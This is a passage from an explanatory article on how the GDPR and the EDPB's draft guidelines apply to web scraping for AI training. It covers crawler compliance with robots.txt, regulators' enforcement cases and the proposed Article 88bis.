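Visitors can give any name, so the website's owner should check the name in the log before accusing anyone. The easiest way is to compare the visitor's network address with those in the developer's public notice.

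If the developer hasn't published any, the owner can look up which company's network the request came from. Kim, Bock and colleagues used this method on the logs of 36 websites run by their university in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). They found that 99.76% of the visits under the name of OpenAI's GPTBot came from Microsoft's network. When at least 90% of a crawler's visits came from one network, the researchers treated visits from any other network as probable impostors. They found such visits for 18 crawlers, but usually fewer than five for each.

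The method can overcount or undercount impostors. It flagged AhrefsBot visits from a network that, judging by its name, belongs to Ahrefs, the company that runs the crawler, so those visits may have been genuine. The university had also blocked many impostors before they reached the logs, so impostors may be more common on other sites.

### What a log can't show

Many visitors don't identify themselves. In the university's logs, recognised crawlers made about 42% of some 762,000 visits. The rest came from people and from programs with no recognisable name, and the two are hard to tell apart.

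A log also contains nothing about companies that got the pages from somebody else. If the home-repair developer bought a copy of the forum from a data broker, or took it from Common Crawl's archive, the forum's log would at most show visits by the broker's or Common Crawl's crawler. The owner also can't learn from the log what happened to a page after the server sent it. The developer may have deleted it an hour later, used it for a search index, or trained a model on it.

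Someone has to ask the developer those questions. The forum's owner can only request an answer, but a data protection authority can order the developer to hand over its records and give access to its equipment. The authority can then compare the records with the forum's log. If the developer's notice says that it collected data from 4 to 18 March, but the log shows RepairBot visiting from the developer's own addresses in May, the developer has to explain the discrepancy.

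### How often crawlers obey

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment on one busy site, using four versions of its robots.txt file for two weeks each. The first was the site's normal file, which closed only a few addresses to crawlers. The second set a 30-second wait between pages, the third closed everything except one directory, and the fourth closed the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search engines. For each crawler, the researchers calculated the share of its activity that followed the rules, always counting requests for robots.txt itself as compliant.

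On average, crawlers complied with the delay 62% of the time, with the one-directory rule 31% of the time and with the full ban 26% of the time. The researchers conclude that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter rules.

That is true of all the crawlers together, but not of those that gather training data. This group, which the researchers call AI data scrapers, scored 56% on the delay, 35% on the one-directory rule and 77% on the full ban. The first three crawlers in this table belong to it, and the other two work for AI search services:

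| Crawler | Operator | 30-second delay | One directory open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Applebot | Apple | 84.1% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |

OpenAI and Anthropic promise that their crawlers respect robots.txt, and both crawlers obeyed the full ban. ByteDance makes no such promise, and its crawler, Bytespider, almost completely ignored the ban. In a smaller study that Kim and colleagues cite, six of the seven AI crawlers obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The exception was again Bytespider, whose operator had not promised this.

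Apple promises to respect robots.txt, and its crawling policy explains Applebot's poor result of 4.3%. According to Apple's help page, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot if a file names Googlebot but not Applebot. The university's file did that, and it let Googlebot in. Applebot still didn't comply with the standard, under which it should have followed the file's rules for all other crawlers.

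The scores for the delay matter least here because the delay isn't part of the official standard and protects the server from overload without changing which data a crawler copies. Many crawlers also met the delay by default, so the scores make it look better respected than it was.

The experiment covers one American university site in early 2025, and crawlers may behave differently now. The researchers tried the versions one after another, so they can't fully separate the effect of a stricter rule from changes over time. For instance, GPTBot may have obeyed the full ban better than the one-directory rule partly because OpenAI changed something in between.

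A site owner who blocks crawlers in robots.txt may have to wait until they next fetch the file. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers fetched robots.txt at least once every week. These bots mostly fetch pages to answer users' questions, so the figure is weak evidence of how training crawlers behave.

### Newer figures from European publishers

TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access to their sites, has published figures for the first half of 2026 covering 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. According to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026), AI bots ignored robots.txt instructions nearly three times as often on the median European site as on the median North American site, and scraped the European one four times as much.

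Digiday doesn't specify whether "three times as often" refers to the number of visits that broke the rules or the share of visits that did. If it is the number, the figures would suggest that bots complied at a slightly higher rate in Europe, because they made four times as many visits there but only three times as many that broke the rules. If it is the share, European publishers have a much stronger complaint.

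TollBit has a commercial interest, since publishers are more likely to buy its services if they think AI companies are ignoring them. Its sample also consists of its own customers. Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news media association INMA, told Digiday that the mix of publishers in the sample might explain the gap. He and TollBit's cofounder both suggest another explanation, that AI companies want more text in languages other than English. Piechota calculates that pages on European country domains grew from 4.75% of Common Crawl's pages in 2009 to almost 30% in 2026.

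In Cloudflare's data, North American publishers consistently receive more bot requests in total than European ones, although bots make up a larger share of all requests to European publishers. DataDome, which sells bot-blocking services, doesn't find a consistent gap between the regions. These comparisons measure how much bots visit, so they don't contradict TollBit's claim about obedience.

An authority could use TollBit's figures to decide where to investigate, but it couldn't fine anyone based on a median. It would need logs from specific sites and the name of a specific company.

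### Which authority acts, and what it can order

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", if a company scrapes data about people in several countries and has its main European establishment in one of them, that country's authority takes the lead. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on Apple, Google, Meta, X and OpenAI, which have their regional headquarters there. A company with no establishment in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) may have to deal with every national authority separately.

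Anyone whose data a developer has scraped can complain to an authority. A forum's owner can also send the authority the forum's logs, although the GDPR gives owners no formal right to complain about the use of other people's data.

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority can warn a company that planned scraping would probably break the law. If the company does break the law, the authority can reprimand it, order it to comply or delete data, restrict or ban the processing, and fine it. An order to delete a training set could easily be worse for a developer than a fine.

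The maximum fine for breaching core principles such as data minimisation, the rules on legal basis, or people's rights is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The 4% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million. For some other breaches, such as not having a proper contract with a scraping firm, the maximum is €10 million or 2%. Every fine must also be proportionate.

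### The five steps before a fine

On 17 September 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of *Guidelines 04/2026*, on when authorities should fine a company and when another measure is enough. The consultation on it ended on 13 November. As Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on GDPR Fines and Other Corrective Powers* (2026) explains, an authority would ask:

1. Does the infringement carry a fine?
2. Can the party under investigation be liable for it?
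3. Did that party act intentionally or negligently?
4. Was the infringement minor?
5. Would a fine be effective, proportionate and dissuasive in this case?

Suppose RepairBot copied 4,000 member profiles from the forum that had closed them. The authority would start with data minimisation, because a repair chatbot doesn't need people's profiles. The developer is the controller and can be liable. According to Mondaq (2026), it generally couldn't avoid liability by showing that an employee had ignored instructions or that a hired scraping firm had broken its contract.

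To establish negligence, the authority wouldn't have to prove that the developer knew it was breaking the law, only that it was in a position to know. A developer that had saved the forum's robots.txt file would have trouble arguing that it wasn't. Legal and risk assessments written before the crawl could help the developer, but it might still be fined.

The fourth step will often decide the matter. For a minor infringement, the authority should normally issue a reprimand instead of a fine. For anything more serious, the board wants a strong presumption in favour of a fine. The authority would consider how many people the infringement affected, how long it lasted, how much damage it did and what the developer did about it. Deleting the profiles in April, before hearing of any investigation, would count more in the developer's favour than deleting them in June after a letter from the authority.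 Steps that the GDPR requires anyway will rarely count.

The scraping guidelines could make it easier to prove negligence. Mondo's *Kada povreda zaštite podataka vodi do novčane kazne* (2026) reports that, under the draft on fines, a company can't blindly follow outside legal advice when there are clear EDPB guidelines on the issue. This argument is weaker while the scraping guidelines are still a draft. Once the board adopts the final version, a developer that crawls sites closed to it will find it much harder to claim that it couldn't have known the authorities' view.

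It is less certain that authorities will fine more often. Mondaq points out that they don't consistently follow the board's 2022 guidelines on calculating fines. The trade news site PPC Land reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totalling €47,000. But an authority that departs from a clear presumption without good reasons may have to defend its decision in court.

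Courts also check whether authorities have considered fault. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the authority hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality. An authority that worked through the third and fifth steps would be less likely to lose a case on those grounds.

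### What happened to earlier cases

European authorities have acted several times over the data used to train AI, but have little to show in fines:

| Company | What the authority did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Italy fined it €15 million in 2024 over ChatGPT | A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 |
| Meta | Ireland got it to pause plans to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024 | Meta went ahead in May 2025 with more safeguards |
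| X | Ireland went to court in August 2024 to stop it training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts | X agreed to stop using the data permanently, and the case closed in September 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Italy banned the Chinese AI service | The ban was still in force in March 2026 |

The OpenAI fine was the first under the GDPR for generative AI. Italy's authority, the Garante, had found among other things that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The court annulled the fine because the Garante no longer had the power to impose it, and did not consider whether this finding was correct.

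When the Garante began its investigation, OpenAI had no recognised establishment in Europe, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment. The Garante still adopted its decision that November, arguing that the one-stop shop didn't apply to infringements that were already over. The court disagreed. Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* explains that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland because it hadn't yet made a final decision when OpenAI's status changed.

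The court relied heavily on an EDPB opinion from 2019 about companies that move or set up their main establishment during an investigation. The board's guidance can therefore help companies as well as authorities in disputes between them. When the judgment came out, the Garante wasn't yet ready to say whether it would appeal. Unless a higher court reverses the judgment, it is now up to the DPC to decide whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

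Temporary measures have had more effect than fines. The Garante briefly banned ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, and within weeks OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training, and age checks. In the 2024 case against X, the DPC used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *X halts data processing for AI model*, that section lets the DPC ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing when people's rights need urgent protection. No lead authority in Europe had taken such a step before.

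These agreements leave the law unsettled, because when a company stops voluntarily, there is no ruling on whether it had to. Such a ruling could come from the inquiry the DPC opened in April 2025 into whether X had lawfully used its European users' public posts to train Grok. *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* (Gerke, 2026) mentions the inquiry but gives no result.

The Irish cases are also an imperfect guide to the scraping draft, because Meta and X wanted to use posts from their own platforms, which the draft doesn't cover. Unlike Meta, a developer that scrapes other companies' websites can't notify the users or offer them an opt-out in an app, so it might not be able to end a dispute on similar terms.

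### X and the Grok Bot data

The most recent case concerns X's use of data gathered by Grok Bot, its AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user). X began training AI models on this data in late October 2026. Some of it was third-party data, meaning personal data about someone other than the user. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, citing Politico Europe, gives the example of holiday photos that a person sends to a friend who uses the agent. Third-party data also includes personal data that the agent collects on the internet.

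In November, DPC commissioner Dale Sunderland told Politico that the DPC had expressed serious concerns over several weeks and had asked X to suspend the processing. X confirmed that it had suspended it. The DPC has not found that X broke the law, and is still establishing what happened. X didn't respond to Politico's request for comment.

Sunderland says authorities must check whether companies may lawfully train models on what agents collect, but does not object to agents themselves. Gerke similarly says that when a user gives an agent material for a task, the company doesn't automatically gain permission to train on the personal data in it. For example, someone who asks Grok Bot to sort holiday photos wants an album, and the other people in the photos may not know that an agent is involved.

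The DPC is also talking to a second company, which it hasn't named, about similar plans. The Insider reports that this company hasn't started the processing. Under the draft on fines, a warning applies before any infringement has occurred, so the DPC could warn the company about those plans but not fine it for them.

### Would the scraping draft cover agents?

The EDPB defines scraping in the draft as using automated tools to extract and store information from publicly available web services, and it limits the guidelines to data from outside the organisation. It doesn't mention agents, so whether the guidelines apply to an agent's data depends on where the data came from.

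An agent asked to compare local plumbers might open twenty public websites. A company that keeps those pages to train a model seems to fall within the definition, because an automated tool has extracted and stored public information from outside sources and the company uses it for generative AI. The effect on the people named on the pages is much the same whether a user's question or a list of addresses sent the program there.

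The draft probably doesn't cover the holiday photos, because they come from a private exchange rather than a public website. It probably doesn't cover the user's emails either, or pages that the agent can open only because the user has logged in. A company might also call all of this its own data because it arrived through its own product. The GDPR would still apply to the company, as the DPC's intervention shows.

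Even for public pages, the six steps before collection are hard to apply to an agent, because the developer can't know in advance which pages users will ask it to open. The developer could instead treat the user's task and the training as separate operations. The agent would fetch whatever the user needs, and the developer would afterwards discard any pages that didn't come from sources it had already approved for training.

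That would also help with robots.txt. A site's owner may allow agents that bring in customers but refuse AI training, and a company that saved every page its agents opened would ignore that refusal. To respect it, the company would have to check the site's rules for training crawlers before saving a page, even if its agent was allowed to open it.

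## Planning while the guidelines are still a draft

If the home-repair developer wants to crawl its forums in January 2027 and start training in March, it will almost certainly have to do both before the EDPB adopts the final scraping guidelines.

Two other sets of guidelines suggest how long the final scraping guidelines could take. The EDPB closed its consultation on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, on 31 October 2025 and finished those guidelines in September 2026. At that pace, it would finish the scraping guidelines in September 2027. The guidelines on legitimate interest took much longer, 25 months from the first version in October 2024 to the final one in November 2026. If the scraping guidelines also took 25 months from their first draft, they would be finished in August 2028. The estimate based on the blockchain guidelines, November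 2027, falls between these two dates.

The developer shouldn't expect a grace period once the final version appears. Guidelines interpret law that is already in force, so an authority could apply a stricter final reading to a crawl from January 2027. The developer could answer that it had followed the only text available at the time, which would help against an accusation of negligence but wouldn't make the crawl lawful.

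### What can't wait

The developer has to meet the GDPR's own requirements now, whatever happens to the draft. This table separates them from the points that the EDPB could still change:

| Subject | What the GDPR already requires | What the EDPB could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Collecting only the personal data the model needs | The list of six steps, including the inventory and the look at synthetic data |
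| Sites that refuse scraping | Weighing what users could reasonably expect | Leaving out every site that clearly refuses |
| Children | Giving their interests particular weight | Leaving out sites used mainly by minors |
| Special categories | An exception under Article 9 | The search-engine argument and its four conditions |
| Informing people | Individual notices, or a public one if the exception applies | A searchable list of websites and page addresses |
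| Objections | Handling them when people object | An opt-out list before collection |

The last column gives the authorities' current view of how to meet the requirements in the middle column. A developer can meet a requirement another way, but it should write down how and why.

The row on special categories differs from the others because the search-engine argument helps developers. If the board narrows that argument in the final version, a developer that relied on it could lose its defence for data it has already used. The home-repair developer should therefore filter out remarks about people's health as thoroughly as it can, even if the draft requires less.

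The developer needs a public notice that names its thirty forums, but it can build a search tool for individual page addresses later, if the board still recommends one. It can also wait to support the new preference signals that the IETF is drafting until sites start using them.

### Which choices are hard to undo

Some decisions become much more expensive to change once the crawl or the training has begun:

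| Decision | Easy to change until | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Which sites and parts of pages to copy | The crawl starts | Delete the copies |
| Whether people can opt out in advance | The crawl starts | Handle objections one at a time |
| Whether to save page addresses, dates and robots.txt files | The crawl starts | Very little, because sites change |
| What to filter out | Training starts | Retrain the model or filter its answers |
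| Whether to publish the weights | Publication | Nothing about copies that others have downloaded |

The developer should spend most of its effort on the first four before January. It can improve an output filter every week, but a model can't easily unlearn what it has learned. *Regulating the Irreversible*, on the Privacy World blog, points out that the EDPB acknowledges this.

One of the thirty forums has a robots.txt file that bars GPTBot but not RepairBot, and the board may or may not decide that such a file "clearly opposes" scraping. If the developer leaves the forum out and the final version permits copying it, the developer can add the posts to its next model. If the developer includes the forum and the final version forbids copying it, the developer may have to retrain. Suppose the posts would improve the chatbot by an amount worth €5,000, and retraining would cost €60,000. Leaving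 the forum out is then cheaper if the chance of having to retrain is more than one in twelve. Fines and the interests of the forum's users, which are not included in this calculation, are further reasons for caution.

A developer with a stronger need for a doubtful source could save it for the last stage of training and keep a copy of the model from before that stage. When Fan and colleagues restored medical sites at the end of training, the last stage used 100 billion of 1.7 trillion tokens, so repeating it without those sites would have taken about 6% of the total training. This would not help with a site that clearly refuses scraping, because the board expects developers not to copy such a site at all.

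### What respondents want changed

By mid-November, the EDPB had not published any responses on its consultation page. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how many developers, publishers or researchers took part, or what most of them wanted.

EPIC, the American privacy group that objected to the exclusion of data brokers, has published its own response. EPIC believes companies can almost never lawfully scrape the web for AI training, and it wants the board to state more firmly when they can't.

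This has some merit, since few real projects resemble Example 7, the text model that would generally pass the balancing test. Companies would also find it harder to interpret a clear statement in their own favour than a list of factors.

But the board could hardly adopt EPIC's position without abandoning its own. It accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can support AI development, and the EU's Court of Justice expects controllers and authorities to apply the test case by case. If the guidelines said that scraping nearly always fails, a developer could complain that the authority had decided its case in advance. The board could give EPIC part of what it wants by adding more examples of projects that fail the balancing test. Only Example 6, the voice tool, clearly fails it now. An unfiltered crawl of the open web for a text model would be an obvious second example.

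Companies that depend on scraping want changes in the other direction. Hinfey of Zyte, for instance, has publicly objected to the weight the board gives robots.txt.

The board's consultation on the Digital Services Act drew 33 responses, including 18 from companies and business associations, five from non-governmental organisations, and four each from public authorities and academic institutions. Businesses mostly raised practical problems, while the non-governmental organisations asked for stricter protection, particularly for minors and against profiling.

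Many of the changes the board then made were clarifications. It rewrote an example about manipulative website design because the first version risked covering harmless designs too. It also added a paragraph on the legal basis for platforms that voluntarily search for illegal content, and accepted that other laws may justify storing a user's age. It rejected some other requests. If it treats the scraping draft the same way, it is more likely to explain what "clearly oppose" means than to drop the sixth step.

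The board sometimes changes the substance of its drafts, as it did in the guidelines on legitimate interest when it changed how much weight legally required safeguards carry. A developer would be wise not to let its whole assessment depend on one disputed paragraph.

### The proposed Article 88bis

A change to the GDPR would matter more than any change to the guidelines, because authorities and courts would have to follow it. The European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c on legitimate interest and AI as part of the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments have since changed their position on it several times.

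European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) traces the article through the drafts. It was still in the text in February 2026. In April, the governments explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In May, the Council's presidency moved it to a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break, your rights are not* (2026), a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland then stopped the data package at the end of June. The Irish presidency put the article back as Article 88bis on 3 September, and the Council agreed its position on 21 October.

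Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position. The privacy group noyb counts Germany among the supporters, but Rudl's account is more specific and includes one German objection, the lack of a prior impact assessment.

### Would the article presume a legitimate interest?

Accounts of Article 88bis differ sharply. In *AI* (2026), noyb says that using personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, because the law would assume the company has an overriding legitimate interest. The Paypers (2026) and other outlets repeated this claim.

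The known drafts don't go that far. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quotes the September version, under which a company "may" process personal data for AI based on a legitimate interest "in accordance with Article 6(1)(f)", which contains the three-part test. European Law Blog concludes that the test would formally remain in place, and Rudl reports that the agreed position on data protection matches the compromise from early October. A developer would therefore still have to show that it needs the data and that people's interests don't override its own.

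The article could still make the test easier to pass. European Law Blog warns that legislators would partly decide in advance, for everyone who develops or operates AI, whether the interest is legitimate. A favourable answer at the start could influence the rest of the assessment. According to the blog, the Council's shorter version reduces this problem but doesn't solve it.

Article 88bis would save the home-repair developer almost no work, because selling a repair chatbot is already a legitimate interest. A company that scrapes much of the web for purposes it can't yet describe would benefit more, because it has the most trouble stating a precise interest.

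The Council also extended the article to the interests of third parties. The Commission's version mentioned only the controller's interests, so it would not have covered a repair forum that licenses its users' posts to a developer. The forum is the controller when it hands over the posts, but the interest in building a model belongs to the developer. The October draft covers the interests of both the controller and third parties.

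### Would it narrow the definition of personal data?

The Paypers reports that the member states want to narrow the definition of personal data, so that user IDs and IP addresses would often fall outside the GDPR. But according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council keeps the definition and adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal data.

The two accounts can be reconciled. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that the September draft leaves the general definition of personal data unchanged but states that pseudonymised data aren't personal for an organisation that can't identify the people in them. Lewis Silkin notes that this follows the Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. Whether the draft narrows the law therefore depends partly on how strictly authorities had been interpreting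 the law.

It may change little for scraped text. If a data broker replaced every nickname on a forum with a code and sold the posts, the buyer could usually find the original posts, nicknames included, with a search engine while they were still online. That would weaken the buyer's argument that it had no way to identify anyone. The argument would be stronger if the forum had closed and no copy remained online.

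### The arguments over the reform

The Commission presents the AI provision as a clarification of existing law. The EDPB already accepts legitimate interest for AI in principle, but its opinion doesn't bind courts, and an article in the GDPR would. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) raised a similar objection in June, after the governments had moved much of the reform into recitals and EDPB guidance. It argued that recitals can influence how people interpret a law but aren't binding, and that the compromise gave the EDPB a larger role. In The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the Irish minister Helen McEntee says the Council's position simplifies the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights".

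The clarification would help a company that worries an authority might insist on consent. It would give less certainty than its supporters suggest, because it would not resolve disputes about necessity and the balancing test, which make up most disputes about scraping.

noyb objects that the article would cover people who have never used an AI company's products, and data they entered decades ago. That is true, but it is also true of scraping based on legitimate interest today. Its criticism of the safeguards is more telling. The Council added references to the right to object and to the duty to take technical and organisational measures, both of which already apply to any company that relies on legitimate interest.

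The group's chairman, Max Schrems, also objects to a special rule for one technology. In Cybernews' *AI companies could gain wider access to Europeans’ personal data*, he says that something illegal in a spreadsheet would become legal if an AI agent did it. He exaggerates, since the three-part test would apply to the agent too, but his objection is sound because the GDPR's recitals call for rules that don't depend on the technique a company uses. European Law Blog adds that the article applies to the "operation" of AI, a term that neither the reform nor the AI Act defines, so it would cover what users type into a chatbot as well as training data.

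The European Publishers Council's *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026) makes a different complaint, that the text accommodates AI developers, who may use data about people who have never heard of them, but restricts what newspapers can do with data about readers who chose to visit their sites. The publishers want more freedom for themselves, so their complaint wouldn't necessarily lead to stricter rules on scraping.

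### Which of the six steps would survive

All six steps would probably still apply, because they come from data minimisation, which applies whatever the legal basis for processing, and Article 88bis concerns only that legal basis. The home-repair developer would still have to consider synthetic data, write its criteria, draw up an inventory and filter out bank details.

The fifth step would also remain, although the reform would add an exception, Article 9(2)(k), for residual special categories of data in AI training material. The exception could give the developer of the news-summarising model a stronger argument than the comparison with search engines. It wouldn't help the company that scraped forty patient forums, because the health data on those forums aren't residual.

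The sixth step is the most vulnerable, mainly because its link to data minimisation is already weak. If the board moved it to the balancing test, it would still survive, because Article 88bis keeps that test. A developer might then argue that legislators had recognised the value of AI and that a robots.txt file should carry less weight.

Article 25a could limit the six steps more than Article 88bis could, because the steps apply only to personal data. If a company bought coded records and couldn't identify anyone from them, the GDPR wouldn't apply to its use of those records, but it would still apply to the company that scraped the originals.

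### Where the European Parliament stands

The Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. The Paypers, relying on noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members have defended the current ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. After adopting its position, the Parliament will negotiate the final wording with the Council and the Commission. Lewis Silkin reports that EU leaders want to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027.

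Even after that, the Court of Justice might strike down the new article. Schrems has said he is willing to challenge it there, and the court has struck down EU laws and decisions on personal data before.

On this timetable, the reform and the final scraping guidelines could arrive within months of each other. The board might wait for the new wording, or publish first and revise later. The home-repair developer can't wait for either if it wants to crawl in January, so it needs a legal basis under the current GDPR on the day RepairBot starts. If the law later permits sources the developer left out, the developer can collect them then.
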